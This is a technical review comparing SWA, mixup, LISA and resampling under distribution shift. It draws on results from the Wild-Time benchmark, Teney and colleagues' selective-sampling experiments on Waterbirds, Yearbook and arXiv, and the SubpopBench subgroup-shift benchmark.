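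LISA blends backgrounds without fully randomising them, so this theory does not apply to it directly. Still, the theory offers a plausible reason why LISA helps with hospital stains but not with wildlife cameras. Even on Camelyon17, LISA is far from the best option. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on that dataset without any special augmentation and reached 96.0% accuracy on the unseen hospital.

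## SWA, mixup and LISA compared on data that change over time: Wild-Time

Earlier tests of SWA, mixup and LISA used different datasets, networks and baselines, so their results are hard to compare. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) ran all three methods under one protocol in *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of data that change over time. It has five datasets and six tasks, and models train on earlier years and predict later ones. SWA and mixup each beat ERM on two tasks, and LISA, which Yao also helped to develop, beat it on three. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs.

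### Five datasets split by date

| Task | Input | Prediction | Training years | Test years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | US high-school portraits | Male or female | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 |
| FMoW-Time | Satellite images | One of 62 land uses | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 |
| Readmission | Diagnosis and treatment codes | Return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |
| Mortality | Diagnosis and treatment codes | Death in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |
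| HuffPost | News headlines | One of 11 news categories | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 |
| arXiv | Titles of research papers | One of 172 subject categories | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 |

For FMoW-Time, the table follows the benchmark's counts of examples per year, although its main text has the test period start in 2016.

The data in Wild-Time change naturally over time. In yearbook portraits, hairstyles, glasses and the habit of smiling for the camera change. In research papers, "neural network attack" was once mostly a computer security phrase and later became common in machine learning. Class proportions also drift on every task, so part of the shift is label shift.

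To measure ID accuracy, Yao and colleagues set aside some examples from each training period, usually a tenth. For OOD accuracy, they compute a score $R_t$ for each test period $t$ and report the average and the worst period:

$$\mathrm{Avg}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}R_t,\qquad \mathrm{Worst}=\min_{t\in\mathcal T}R_t.$$

If a model scores 90%, 80% and 60% in three test years, its average is 76.7% and its worst-period score is 60%, however many examples each year has. The score is accuracy on every task except mortality, where it is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so random guessing scores 50% on average.

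For each dataset, Yao and colleagues tried dividing years that put 40% to 80% of the data in training, and kept the one with the largest gap between ERM's ID and OOD accuracy. The gaps are therefore larger than an arbitrary year would give. This choice may also slightly favour the other methods, because it tends to pick splits on which ERM happened to do badly.

SWA and mixup had little tuning of their own. Mixup used the same settings as ERM. SWA used ERM's learning rate, which may be too low for SWA on some tasks, and default values for its other settings.

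LISA used only its same-label rule and ignored the dates, which makes it mixup within each class. Ignoring the dates hardly matters on Yearbook, because with 41 training years, a random partner with the same label comes from a different year about 97% of the time. The hospital data have only two training periods of three years each, so about half the pairs come from the same period.

### Scores on the six tasks

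The table gives average scores in percent, with standard deviations over three random seeds for the OOD results.

| Task | ERM, ID | ERM, OOD | SWA, OOD | Mixup, OOD | LISA, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 97.99 | 79.50 ± 6.23 | 84.25 ± 3.06 | 76.72 ± 1.35 | 83.65 ± 4.61 |
| FMoW-Time | 58.07 | 54.07 ± 0.25 | 54.06 ± 0.23 | 53.67 ± 0.49 | 52.33 ± 0.42 |
| Readmission | 73.00 | 61.33 ± 3.45 | 59.10 | 58.82 ± 4.03 | 56.90 ± 0.95 |
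| Mortality (AUC) | 90.89 | 72.89 ± 8.96 | 69.53 ± 1.60 | 73.69 ± 7.83 | 76.34 ± 8.94 |
| HuffPost | 79.40 | 70.42 ± 1.15 | 70.98 ± 0.05 | 71.18 ± 1.17 | 69.99 ± 0.60 |
| arXiv | 53.78 | 45.94 ± 0.97 | 44.36 ± 0.77 | 45.12 ± 0.71 | 47.82 ± 0.47 |

SWA's readmission score is 59.10% in the paper's main results but 59.88% (standard deviation 5.48) in its appendix. Both are below ERM's.

Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20% from ID to OOD data, but in their own scores, ERM's mean drop over the six tasks is 11.5 points, or 14.6% of its ID score. The largest relative drop on any task is 19.8%, for mortality, so the average cannot be 20%.

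When Yao and colleagues added examples from the test years to the training data, ERM's accuracy reached 94.57% on Yearbook's later portraits and rose from 45.94% to 52.12% on arXiv, so the later data are not simply harder. On readmission, however, the same change lowered accuracy from 61.33% to 57.18%, which suggests a problem with that task.

Several of the largest differences between methods are the least certain. SWA's 4.75-point gain on Yearbook is about 1.2 standard errors, and LISA's 3.45-point gain on mortality is about half a standard error. The clearest results are LISA's 1.74-point loss on FMoW-Time, at about six standard errors, and its 1.88-point gain on arXiv, at about three. SWA's loss on arXiv and LISA's loss on readmission are each a little over two standard errors. No other difference exceeds 1.3. With only three runs, the standard errors are rough estimates.

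Using worst-period scores instead of averages rarely changes whether a method beats ERM. On Yearbook, for example, ERM scored 63.09% in its worst year, SWA 67.90%, mixup 58.70% and LISA 68.53%.

### The Yearbook result

On Yearbook, ERM's average accuracy fell from 97.99% on the training years to 79.50% on later ones. SWA averaged 84.25% on the later years, the highest of the 13 methods in the benchmark, which closes about a quarter of that gap. But SWA's lead of 4.75 points over ERM is smaller than the standard deviation of ERM's runs, 6.23 points.

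SWA's results varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.06 points. Its OOD standard deviation was lower than ERM's on five of the six tasks, all except Readmission. This fits the idea that averaging reduces the effect of chance on a single run, but three runs are too few to measure the variation well.

Part of SWA's 4.75-point gain in OOD accuracy may come from its better ID accuracy, which was 98.46% against 97.99% for ERM. If OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy along a line of slope one on probit axes, starting from the ERM result, SWA would reach 82.4% OOD accuracy. That leaves 1.8 points of the gain unexplained.

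LISA's OOD accuracy rose to 83.65% while its ID accuracy fell to 96.56%, so higher ID accuracy cannot explain the OOD gain. LISA had a smaller ID–OOD gap than SWA (12.91 points against 14.21) but was less accurate on both the earlier and the later portraits.

Accuracy on Yearbook does not fall steadily with time. Models did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, although the 1990s are further from the training years. Fashions can appear and then fade, and a method's average accuracy depends on which decades the test set includes.

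### ID accuracy as a guide to each method

The benchmark's appendix also gives ID scores for every method. The table shows changes from ERM in points.

| Task | SWA, ID | SWA, OOD | Mixup, ID | Mixup, OOD | LISA, ID | LISA, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | +0.47 | +4.75 | −1.57 | −2.78 | −1.43 | +4.15 |
| FMoW-Time | −0.02 | −0.01 | −1.14 | −0.40 | −2.97 | −1.74 |
| Readmission | −0.38 | −2.23 | −2.92 | −2.51 | −2.48 | −4.43 |
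| Mortality (AUC) | −1.36 | −3.36 | −1.14 | +0.80 | −1.60 | +3.45 |
| HuffPost | +1.00 | +0.56 | +0.75 | +0.76 | −1.20 | −0.43 |
| arXiv | −2.36 | −1.58 | −2.38 | −0.82 | −3.06 | +1.88 |

For SWA, the ID and OOD changes have the same sign on all six tasks. Using SWA only where it improved ID accuracy would have been the right choice every time, though on FMoW-Time the choice made no difference. For mixup, the changes have the same sign on five tasks.

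LISA lowered ID accuracy on every task but raised the OOD score on three. Anyone choosing between LISA and ERM by ID accuracy would therefore always have picked ERM, even where LISA did better on later data. Many of these differences are within the noise, but LISA's OOD gain on arXiv is clear, and its ID accuracy was lower there too.

On FMoW-Time, SWA and ERM had nearly identical scores and standard deviations, so averaging may have changed the model very little. On arXiv, the models trained on only 6,000 batches of 64 titles, or 384,000 in total, from a training set of about a million. SWA lost 2.36 points in-distribution there, possibly because the average included many sets of weights from before the model had learned much.

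### Readmission accuracy below a constant guess

The readmission scores are the weakest part of the benchmark. In *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023) found that Wild-Time's model for this task does worse than always predicting the more common outcome. That outcome makes up 77.8% of the validation data and 66.5% of the later test data. ERM scored 73.00% in-distribution and 61.33% on later data, and SWA, mixup and LISA all scored lower.

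Accuracy is misleading here because a model can raise it by predicting the common outcome more often, without getting better at identifying which patients will be readmitted. The highest readmission scores in the benchmark, 77.78% in-distribution and 66.40% on later data, came from elastic weight consolidation, which trains on the periods in order and limits changes to weights that mattered for earlier ones. Both scores are within about 0.1 points of the constant guess, so the model may have learned little more than to predict the common outcome.

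Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad replaced accuracy with AUC, under which a constant guess scores 50%. They also replaced the original transformer with a simpler model that adds up one learned vector for each medical code and passes the sum to a linear classifier. Vanilla mixup then did slightly better than ERM over nine runs, whereas in Wild-Time it had been 2.51 points worse. (Their main experiment, which covers three of the Wild-Time tasks, separates the effect of mixing from that of resampling.)

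Leaving out readmission raises LISA's average change over ERM from +0.5 to +1.5 points, SWA's from −0.3 to +0.1 and mixup's from −0.8 to −0.5. These averages combine accuracy with AUC, so they are only a rough summary. LISA's average gain also comes entirely from Yearbook and mortality, the two tasks with the noisiest ERM results, while its changes on the other three tasks add up to almost zero.

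### Other networks and less training data

Yao and colleagues repeated the comparison of ERM and LISA on two tasks, using two more networks for each. The table gives OOD accuracy in percent.

| Task | Network | ERM | LISA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW-Time | ResNet-18 | 47.95 | 47.59 | −0.36 |
| FMoW-Time | ResNet-50 | 52.91 | 53.17 | +0.26 |
| FMoW-Time | DenseNet (main comparison) | 54.07 | 52.33 | −1.74 |
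| arXiv | DistilBERT (main comparison) | 45.94 | 47.82 | +1.88 |
| arXiv | BERT | 47.51 | 49.05 | +1.54 |
| arXiv | ALBERT | 45.25 | 46.01 | +0.76 |

LISA's gain on arXiv appeared with all three language models, while its clear loss on FMoW-Time appeared only with the DenseNet. The arXiv gain is therefore the most dependable evidence for LISA in this benchmark, but it is modest. Switching ERM from DistilBERT to the larger BERT added 1.57 points, almost as much as LISA did.

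Another test used 30% of the examples from each training period instead of 90%, and did not include SWA. On FMoW-Time, mixup beat ERM by 3.14 points OOD and 2.49 points ID, though it had lost on both with 90%. That fits mixup's role as a regulariser, which should be more useful when data are scarce. LISA's gain on Yearbook became a loss of 2.88 points, which is well within the noise, but it still gained 1.59 points on arXiv.

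With the smaller training sets, mixup and LISA both scored 30.29% on readmission in the worst period, with a standard deviation of zero, probably because their models gave every patient the same, usually wrong, answer. On HuffPost, ERM's ID accuracy dropped from 79.40% to 15.86%, far more than losing two-thirds of the headlines should cause. Something else probably went wrong there, so we can learn little about either method from the HuffPost results.

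### Updating the model as new data arrive

The main comparison trains a model once and tests it on all later periods. Yao and colleagues also ran a data-stream evaluation, which is closer to how an organisation might maintain a model in use. The model trains on each new period in turn and then predicts the next $K$ periods. These are the next ten years for Yearbook, for example, and the next six for arXiv. If $R_{i,j}$ is the score on period $j$ after training on period $i$, the average score is

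$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|K}\sum_{i\in\mathcal T}\ \sum_{j=i+1}^{i+K}R_{i,j}.$$

Yao and colleagues published these results only as curves and concluded that most of the results agreed with the main comparison. The curves are too coarse to rank SWA, mixup and LISA where their scores are close.

None of the three methods uses the order of the years. Sequential fine-tuning does, by training on each year in turn so that the most recent data influence the weights last. On arXiv, it reached 50.31% OOD accuracy in the main comparison, 4.37 points above ERM and 2.49 above LISA. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the gradual shift in the data, which makes recent papers the best guide to the next ones. But on FMoW-Time, sequential fine-tuning scored about ten points below ERM.

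### Later studies of shift over time

Later work has mostly tested other methods. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) reran Yearbook and FMoW-Time with new measures of how models adapt, but compared ERM with feature alignment, sequential training and a self-supervised method. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) included SWA among its starting points on Yearbook. It fitted a new model on features from the trained Wild-Time networks and concluded that correcting for the remaining shift was still important.

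*How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?* (2024) studied how to combine models as new tasks arrive. It found that complex merging techniques improved little on simple weighted averaging, and that the choice of which weights to start from and combine at each step mattered more. The experiments did not test predictions for future years, so they do not show whether weight averaging helps with the kind of shift in Wild-Time.

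Kolesnikov (2023) extended this kind of benchmark to tabular data in *Wild-Tab*. Two of its datasets are for predicting the power consumption of ships, one with simulated and one with real measurements, and the third is for predicting air temperature. The test data differ from the training data both in time and in another condition, such as wind speed or climate. Kolesnikov compared ERM with nine other methods, but not with SWA, mixup or LISA. The best method on each dataset had an OOD error only 0.4% to 3% lower than ERM's, and no method was clearly better overall.

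On the real ship data, changing the validation data used to select ERM models reduced error in shifted conditions far more than replacing ERM with any of the nine methods did. When Kolesnikov selected on validation data from the training conditions, the mean error was 619 kilowatts in those conditions and 2,253 in the shifted test conditions. Selecting on validation data from shifted conditions gave 996 and 1,576, which is much worse in-distribution but 30% lower on the shifted test data.

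## Selective mixup without the mixing: the resampling experiment of Teney and colleagues

A rule for choosing mixup pairs also changes how often the model trains on each class and domain. If every example must have a partner from another class, examples of a rare class are chosen more often than under random pairing, and the training data becomes more balanced. That alone could raise accuracy under some distribution shifts. In *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad tested this idea by choosing pairs as selective mixup does and then training on them unmixed. The best version of selective mixup did better than this resampling alone on three of their five datasets, but not on the other two.

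### How the choice of pairs changes the class proportions

Selective mixup draws the first example of each pair at random from the training data, so on average these examples have the original class proportions. The selection rule affects only the partners. The mixing ratio averages one half, so the model effectively trains on the mean of the original proportions and the partners' proportions.

In Waterbirds, 77% of the training images show land birds and 23% show water birds. A "different class" rule pairs each image with one from the other class, so the partners are 23% land birds and 77% water birds. The images and their partners together are therefore 50% land birds and 50% water birds. With two classes, the split is even whatever the original proportions are.

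With more classes, the proportions become more even but usually not equal. Let $p_j$ be the share of class $j$ in the training data. If the first example belongs to class $i$, its partner comes from the remaining $1-p_i$ of the data and belongs to class $j$ with probability $p_j/(1-p_i)$. The share of class $j$ among the partners is then

$$q_j=\sum_{i\neq j}p_i\,\frac{p_j}{1-p_i}.$$

Suppose the three classes have shares of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The rarest class makes up 0.60 × 0.10/0.40 + 0.30 × 0.10/0.70, or about 0.19, of the partners. The most common class makes up 0.32 and the middle class 0.48. Averaging these with the original shares gives about 0.46, 0.39 and 0.15, from the most common class to the rarest.

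Teney and colleagues prove that different-class pairs never make the class proportions less even. They measure evenness by the entropy,

$$H(p)=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j,$$

which is 0 if all examples belong to one class and highest if all classes are equally common. The theorem states that

$$H(p)\le H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right),$$

with equality only when the classes are already equally common. In the three-class example, the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.01, and the maximum is 1.10.

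The proof uses a different formula for the partners, $q_j=(1-p_j)/(C-1)$ for $C$ classes. This means picking one of the other classes at random and then drawing from it, which would give 0.40, 0.325 and 0.275 in the example. The theorem holds for both ways of choosing partners. Under the first formula, common classes shrink relative to rare ones but never become rarer than them, so the entropy can't fall.

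A "different domain" rule evens out the domain proportions in the same way. It can also change the class proportions if these differ between domains. A "same class" or "same domain" rule on its own changes neither set of proportions, because the partners then have the same proportions as the original data. LISA's rules combine a condition on the class with one on the domain, which does change the proportions.

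### Regression toward the mean

Making the training data more even should help if the test data are more even than the original training data. Teney and colleagues call this property "regression toward the mean" and found it in all five of their datasets. The name comes from statistics, where a less extreme measurement tends to follow an extreme one. But nothing guarantees that classes become more even over time, so they regard the property as an accident of these datasets.

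In the three Wild-Time tasks that Teney and colleagues used (Yearbook, arXiv and readmission), the classes are more evenly balanced in the later years. In Waterbirds and CivilComments, the balance comes from the metric, worst-group accuracy. It gives a group with 56 training images the same importance as one with 3,498, so a model benefits from training as if the groups were equally common.

By the same argument, selective mixup should fail when the classes are as imbalanced in the new domain as in the training data. For example, if a disease is equally rare at a new hospital, a model trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients may diagnose it too often, and balancing would then lower accuracy.

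### Training on the pairs without mixing them

To separate the choice of pairs from the mixing, Teney and colleagues introduced a control called selective sampling:

1. Draw a batch and choose a partner for each example by the rule under test.
2. Put both examples of each pair in the batch, unmixed and with their own labels.
3. Drop half the examples at random, so that the batch is as large as for the other methods.
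4. Update the model with the ordinary loss.

Selective sampling then differs from ERM only in the choice of examples and from selective mixup only in the absence of mixing, so comparing it with each method separates the two effects. Earlier studies of selective mixup left out the comparison with selective sampling.

The experiment covered all the rules based on class and domain, and plain resampling that made the classes, domains or groups equally common. Each method ran with nine random seeds. The final model came from the epoch with the best ID validation score for the Wild-Time tasks, and from the epoch with the best worst-group score for the other two datasets.

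The size of the differences varied a lot between datasets. The charts of worst-group accuracy span about 30 percentage points on Waterbirds and CivilComments, while the charts of worst-period scores span only about six points on Yearbook, five on readmission and two on arXiv. Conclusions about the last three therefore depend on much smaller effects.

### Waterbirds and CivilComments: no benefit from mixing the best pairs

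For Waterbirds, the group sizes are enough to calculate how each rule changes the training data. The table gives each group's expected share in percent.

| Rule | Land bird over land | Land bird over water | Water bird over water | Water bird over land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 73.0 | 3.8 | 22.0 | 1.2 |
| Different class | 47.5 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Same class, different domain | 38.4 | 38.4 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
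| Same domain, different class | 37.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 37.1 |
| Equal groups | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The different-class rule makes the two kinds of bird equally common, but 95% of each kind still appears over its usual background. Both of LISA's rules remove the link between bird and background, even without mixing, but of the two, only the same-domain rule also makes the two kinds of bird equally common.

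The same-domain rule was the best selection rule on Waterbirds, but it did no better than plain resampling with equal groups. The rules also ranked similarly with and without mixing. Teney and colleagues conclude that resampling explains the best rule's entire gain on this dataset. This is consistent with the results in the LISA paper, where upweighting alone achieved about 95% of LISA's gain over ERM on Waterbirds.

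On CivilComments, pairing examples from the same domain and different classes clearly beat every other kind of selective mixup, but this rule did even better without mixing. No combination of pairing, mixing and resampling beat plain resampling with equal groups. The paper's conclusions still list CivilComments among the datasets where mixing can help, which must refer to less successful pairing rules.

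This differs from the result in the LISA paper, where LISA beat upweighting on CivilComments by 3.4 points. Teney and colleagues tested a similar combination of equal groups and same-class, different-domain mixup, and it did not beat resampling. Their main experiment used a much smaller language model with frozen features, which may explain the difference.

### Yearbook and arXiv: separate gains from mixing and resampling

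On Yearbook, vanilla mixup was slightly worse than ERM, while resampling to equal classes clearly helped. When the selected pairs were not mixed, only rules that included "different class" beat ERM, as the resampling explanation predicts. But with mixing, the different-class rule no longer helped, and the same-class rule did significantly better than ERM. Same-class pairs leave the class proportions unchanged, so this gain must come from the mixing.

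The best method on Yearbook combined mixing with resampling, applying same-class mixup to data resampled so that all classes were equally common. This suggests that mixing and resampling have separate benefits.

To check whether resampling also affected the other results, Teney and colleagues measured how far the training data under each rule were from the test data. For the classes, they used the KL divergence between the training and test class proportions. For the images, they averaged the distance from each test image to its closest training image. In most of the nine test periods, models were more accurate when trained under rules that brought the training data closer to the test data.

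The first two test periods showed the opposite trend. Their classes were less balanced than those in the training data, so balancing the training data moved its class distribution further from theirs. This exception supports the explanation, though accuracy differed by only about one to two points within a test period.

Changing class proportions can explain only a small part of the shift on Yearbook. *Drift Happens* (2026) describes the dataset's labels as "approximately balanced over time" and links the loss of accuracy to changes in the portraits and in their relation to the labels. Teney and colleagues also call the imbalance slight. Hairstyles and clothing can change greatly even when the proportions of men and women stay nearly the same.

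The link between class proportions and accuracy was clearest on arXiv. Accuracy rose almost linearly as the KL divergence between the training and test proportions fell, and this pattern held in every test period. Teney and colleagues call the correlation strong but do not give a coefficient.

They then trained a model on data resampled to the test set's actual class proportions. Its accuracy was close to what the line predicted. This method requires information about the test labels, so it can't be used in practice, but its accuracy gives a rough upper limit for methods that try to estimate and correct label shift.

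On arXiv, resampling the training data so that all 172 categories were equally common lowered accuracy so much that the result fell outside the chart. Accuracy fell because the class proportions in the test data were closer to those in the original training data than to an even split. Making the years equally common instead had a milder effect and worked much better.

Mixing raised OOD accuracy by a roughly constant amount at a given distance between training and test proportions. Vanilla mixup also clearly beat ERM. The best method again was a combination, pairing resampling to equal domains with same-class mixup, but it only marginally beat the best selective mixup.

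In the arXiv paper, Teney and colleagues report that training on selective pairs beats ERM even without mixing. If this holds for same-class pairs, which leave the class and domain proportions unchanged, then resampling can't be the only reason for the improvement.

The arXiv results also show a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy. Training on selective pairs without mixing gave much higher ID accuracy than training on the mixed pairs, but lower accuracy on later papers. Someone choosing between the two by ID accuracy would therefore leave out the mixing. LISA had shown a similar trade-off on this task in Wild-Time.

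### Readmission: a weaker case for label shift

With the simpler model and AUC as the score, both vanilla mixup and resampling to equal class frequencies beat ERM on the readmission task. Training on different-class pairs without mixing them matched the resampling result, as expected with two classes, and mixing the pairs raised the score slightly further.

Teney and colleagues attribute these gains mainly to label shift. The table gives the percentage share of the more common outcome in the data and under several training methods.

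| Data or method | Share of the more common outcome |
|---|---|
| Original training data | 78.2 |
| Later test data | 66.5 |
| Resampling to equal classes | 50.0 |
| Different-class pairs | 50.1 |
| Equal classes + vanilla mixup | 64.3 |
| Equal classes + the same pairs unmixed | 64.3 |

The last two methods did best and came closest to the test proportions. Their results were almost identical, so mixing made little difference. The share of 64.3% is roughly the mean of 50% and 78.2%, as expected if one example in each pair came from balanced data and the other from the original data.

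Equal classes may have beaten ERM because balancing helped the model learn more from the rarer outcome. Closeness to the test proportions does not explain the result, since a 50% share is 16.5 points from the test data and ERM's 78.2% is only 11.7 points away. AUC also compares one patient from each class at a time, so a change in class proportions alone does not affect it.

None of the methods performed well on the task, with worst-period AUCs from about 52% to 57%, where 50% is chance. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether selective mixup would help a clinical model that is accurate enough to be useful.

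### Reversing Yearbook

If selective mixup helps because the classes are more balanced in the test data than in the training data, it should hurt when they are less balanced. Teney and colleagues tested this by training on the later Yearbook portraits, from about 1970 to 2010, and testing on those from 1930 to 1970. With this split, balancing the training classes moved their proportions away from those of the test data.

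The methods that had helped in the original direction became harmful. This reversal is stronger evidence than the correlations because it was predicted from the theory, and the invariance account gives no obvious reason to expect it. It also shows that a gain on one test split may not carry over to another, even within the same dataset.

But reversing the years changes more than the class proportions. The model now trains on newer portraits and has to recognise older styles. Same-class mixing had also helped before the reversal, although it does not resample the classes. If it also became harmful, resampling would not explain why. A cleaner test would keep the direction of time fixed and change only the test proportions.

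### Resampling compared with LISA's invariance account

Yao and colleagues had argued that LISA works because blending makes predictions less dependent on the domain. Some of their evidence fits resampling equally well. For example, LISA's advantage over ERM largely disappeared on balanced data, which would also happen if LISA worked by balancing groups.

The linear example with shape and colour doesn't distinguish the two accounts either. Under both of LISA's rules, colour is uncorrelated with the label even in the unmixed pairs, so a linear model trained on those pairs would also ignore colour.

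The measurements of invariance do not settle the question either, because Yao and colleagues did not include upweighting in that comparison. Balancing the groups makes the domain less useful for prediction, so resampling may produce some of the same invariance.

In LISA's experiments with known groups, drawing batches from every group already balanced the training data, so the pairing did not have to. Teney and colleagues instead drew the first example of each pair from the original data, so in their experiment the choice of partners balanced the training data.

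The best evidence that LISA's pairing helps beyond balancing the data comes from another control in the LISA paper. Yao and colleagues combined upweighting with mixup between examples of the same class and domain. This balanced the data and mixed examples, but never across groups. LISA's worst-group accuracy was higher than this control's by 1.7 points on Colored MNIST, 2.1 on Waterbirds, 1.5 on CelebA and 3.3 on CivilComments. These differences are much smaller than LISA's gains over ERM, but balancing alone does not obviously explain them.

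Resampling explains none of LISA's gains on Camelyon17, FMoW, RxRx1 or the Wild-Time tasks, because LISA mixed examples of the same class there regardless of domain, which leaves the proportions of classes and domains unchanged. Its gain on Wild-Time's arXiv task, which appeared with all three language models, must therefore have come from mixing or from chance. The argument that LISA breaks the link between domain and class doesn't explain these gains well either, because the pairs did not have to come from different domains. The general regularising effect of mixing within a class is a more likely reason.

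### Limits of the experiment and later work

All five datasets had previously shown gains from selective mixup, so they were likely to suit the method. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that this kept them from fully testing the predicted failure. The only direct evidence for that failure comes from reversed Yearbook. They also tested only the basic form of selective mixup. Other versions also change the loss, and those changes may interact with resampling.

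The models were small enough to train on a single laptop. The main results on Waterbirds and CivilComments came from linear classifiers on frozen features, so mixing could not change what the network had learned. Tests with fine-tuned networks gave similar results, but the Waterbirds test included only a few methods, and the CivilComments test used one seed and a two-layer language model. On the arXiv dataset, the models trained on a tenth of the data. All methods used hyperparameters tuned for ERM, which may have put mixing at a disadvantage.

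The published LISA code contained unexplained constants that Teney and colleagues could not clarify with its developers. They fixed this and other problems in their own code and reran every baseline, so comparisons within their study are fairer than comparisons with the scores in the LISA paper.

The main claim also became more cautious. The 2023 preprint credits resampling with "much of" the improvements in earlier work, while the 2024 conference version credits it with "some of" them. The later wording fits the Yearbook and arXiv results better.

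Later papers differ in how they treat this explanation. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) summarises the result as showing that resampling often comes close to mixup-based methods. Tan and colleagues repeat the explanation in their work on clinical text but wrongly attribute the class balancing to same-label pairs, when it comes from different-class pairs. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* still describes LISA as a way to make representations less dependent on shortcuts.

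*InterpoLL*, a later form of selective mixing, blends examples that contain a common shortcut with examples of the same class that do not, giving the latter at most half the weight. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) reports that it improved accuracy on minority examples over LISA by 3.4% on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.2% on CivilComments. InterpoLL's pairs also give minority examples more influence, so a comparison with LISA alone does not show how much the blending contributes, but a comparison with the unmixed control would.

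Plain resampling can also fail when training runs too long. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), LaBonte, Hill and colleagues fine-tuned models on class-balanced batches for a long time without early stopping. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments improved at first but then collapsed, ending no better than without balancing. The researchers believe the models overfitted to the few examples of the rarest group, which balanced batches repeat many times. Stopping at the right point appears to prevent the collapse, and Teney and colleagues did choose the best epoch on validation data.

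Removing examples from the larger class avoids this repetition but can discard rare groups within it. Waterbirds has only 184 land birds over water, and cutting land birds to the number of water birds would leave about 56 of those 184. LaBonte and colleagues got better results on Waterbirds and CivilComments by removing some examples from the larger class and repeating examples from the smaller one. Mixing might also reduce overfitting to repeated examples, because each repetition appears in a different blend, but their experiments did not test this.

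## Mixup and LISA when subgroups or data sources shift

LISA's pairing rules can balance the training data, but plain resampling can also do this without mixing examples. Two larger benchmarks compare the two approaches. SubpopBench covers shifts between subgroups in images, text and medical data, and DeconDTN-Toolkit covers text from sources whose outcome rates change. In both, LISA with group labels beat vanilla mixup on average, but a simple way of balancing the data did slightly better than LISA.

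### Four kinds of subgroup shift

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, introduced SubpopBench, with 12 datasets, 20 algorithms and more than 10,000 trained models. They describe each input $x$ by core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which identify the label $y$, and an attribute $a$, such as the background of a photograph. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

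The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which Yang and colleagues assume stays the same at test time. The second is the influence of the attribute, and the third is the frequency of the class. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of water birds have a water background, compared with 26% of all images. If we ignore the core features, a water background therefore multiplies the probability that the bird is a water bird by about 3.7.

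The benchmark distinguishes four kinds of shift: spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance and attribute generalisation. Attribute imbalance means that some attributes are much rarer than others in training, and class imbalance means the same for labels. Attribute generalisation means that some test attributes, such as a new background, never occur in training.

### Results with group labels

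The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent when the algorithms had group labels during training. Resampling draws equal numbers of examples from each group, and reweighting is another name for upweighting.

| Dataset | Kinds of shift | ERM | Mixup | LISA | Resampling | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious, attribute, class | 69.1 | 78.2 | 88.7 | 77.7 | 86.9 |
| CelebA | Spurious, class | 62.6 | 57.8 | 86.5 | 87.4 | 89.7 |
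| MetaShift | Spurious | 82.6 | 81.0 | 84.1 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| CXRMultisite | Spurious, attribute, class | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 19.4 |
| MultiNLI | Attribute | 66.8 | 68.5 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 68.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute | 68.9 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 71.9 | 71.6 |
| CivilComments | Attribute, class | 63.7 | 66.1 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 72.5 |
| CheXpert | Attribute, class | 50.2 | 37.4 | 75.6 | 75.3 | 75.7 |
| MIMICNotes | Class | 18.7 | 22.7 | 58.0 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
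| NICO++ | Attribute, class, new attributes | 37.6 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 40.0 | 41.9 |
| ImageNetBG | New attributes | 81.0 | 82.4 | 76.1 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Living17 | New attributes | 8.7 | 9.3 | 11.3 | 10.3 | 8.7 |

LISA averaged 61.7%, far above mixup's 51.2% but slightly below resampling's 62.0% and reweighting's 63.5%. On Waterbirds, LISA ranked second of the 19 algorithms with results, while mixup ranked tenth. LISA did worse than resampling, reweighting or both on each of the other datasets with a spurious correlation. It ranked first on CivilComments and second on MultiNLI, but led resampling by one point or less on both.

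Neither method was reliable on new attributes. On NICO++, which has photographs of objects in different settings, mixup and LISA both gained about five points over ERM, but that is only two or three images in a test group of about 50. On ImageNetBG, where the test images have new backgrounds, mixup ranked first and LISA last. LISA could not pair images across backgrounds there because the dataset has no background labels.

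CXRMultisite comes closest to a shift between data sources. The task is to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About 90% of the pneumonia cases come from one system and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. ERM, mixup and LISA all had 98.3% average accuracy but 0% worst-group accuracy, because they never predicted pneumonia. Reweighting had somewhat higher worst-group accuracy, but it was still very low.

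On the chest X-rays of CheXpert, LISA raised worst-group accuracy by 25 points over ERM but lowered average accuracy from 86.9% to 79.2%. Precision, the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, fell from 37.6% to 28.8% for the class where it was lowest. Resampling lowered both measures by nearly the same amounts.

### What happens without group labels

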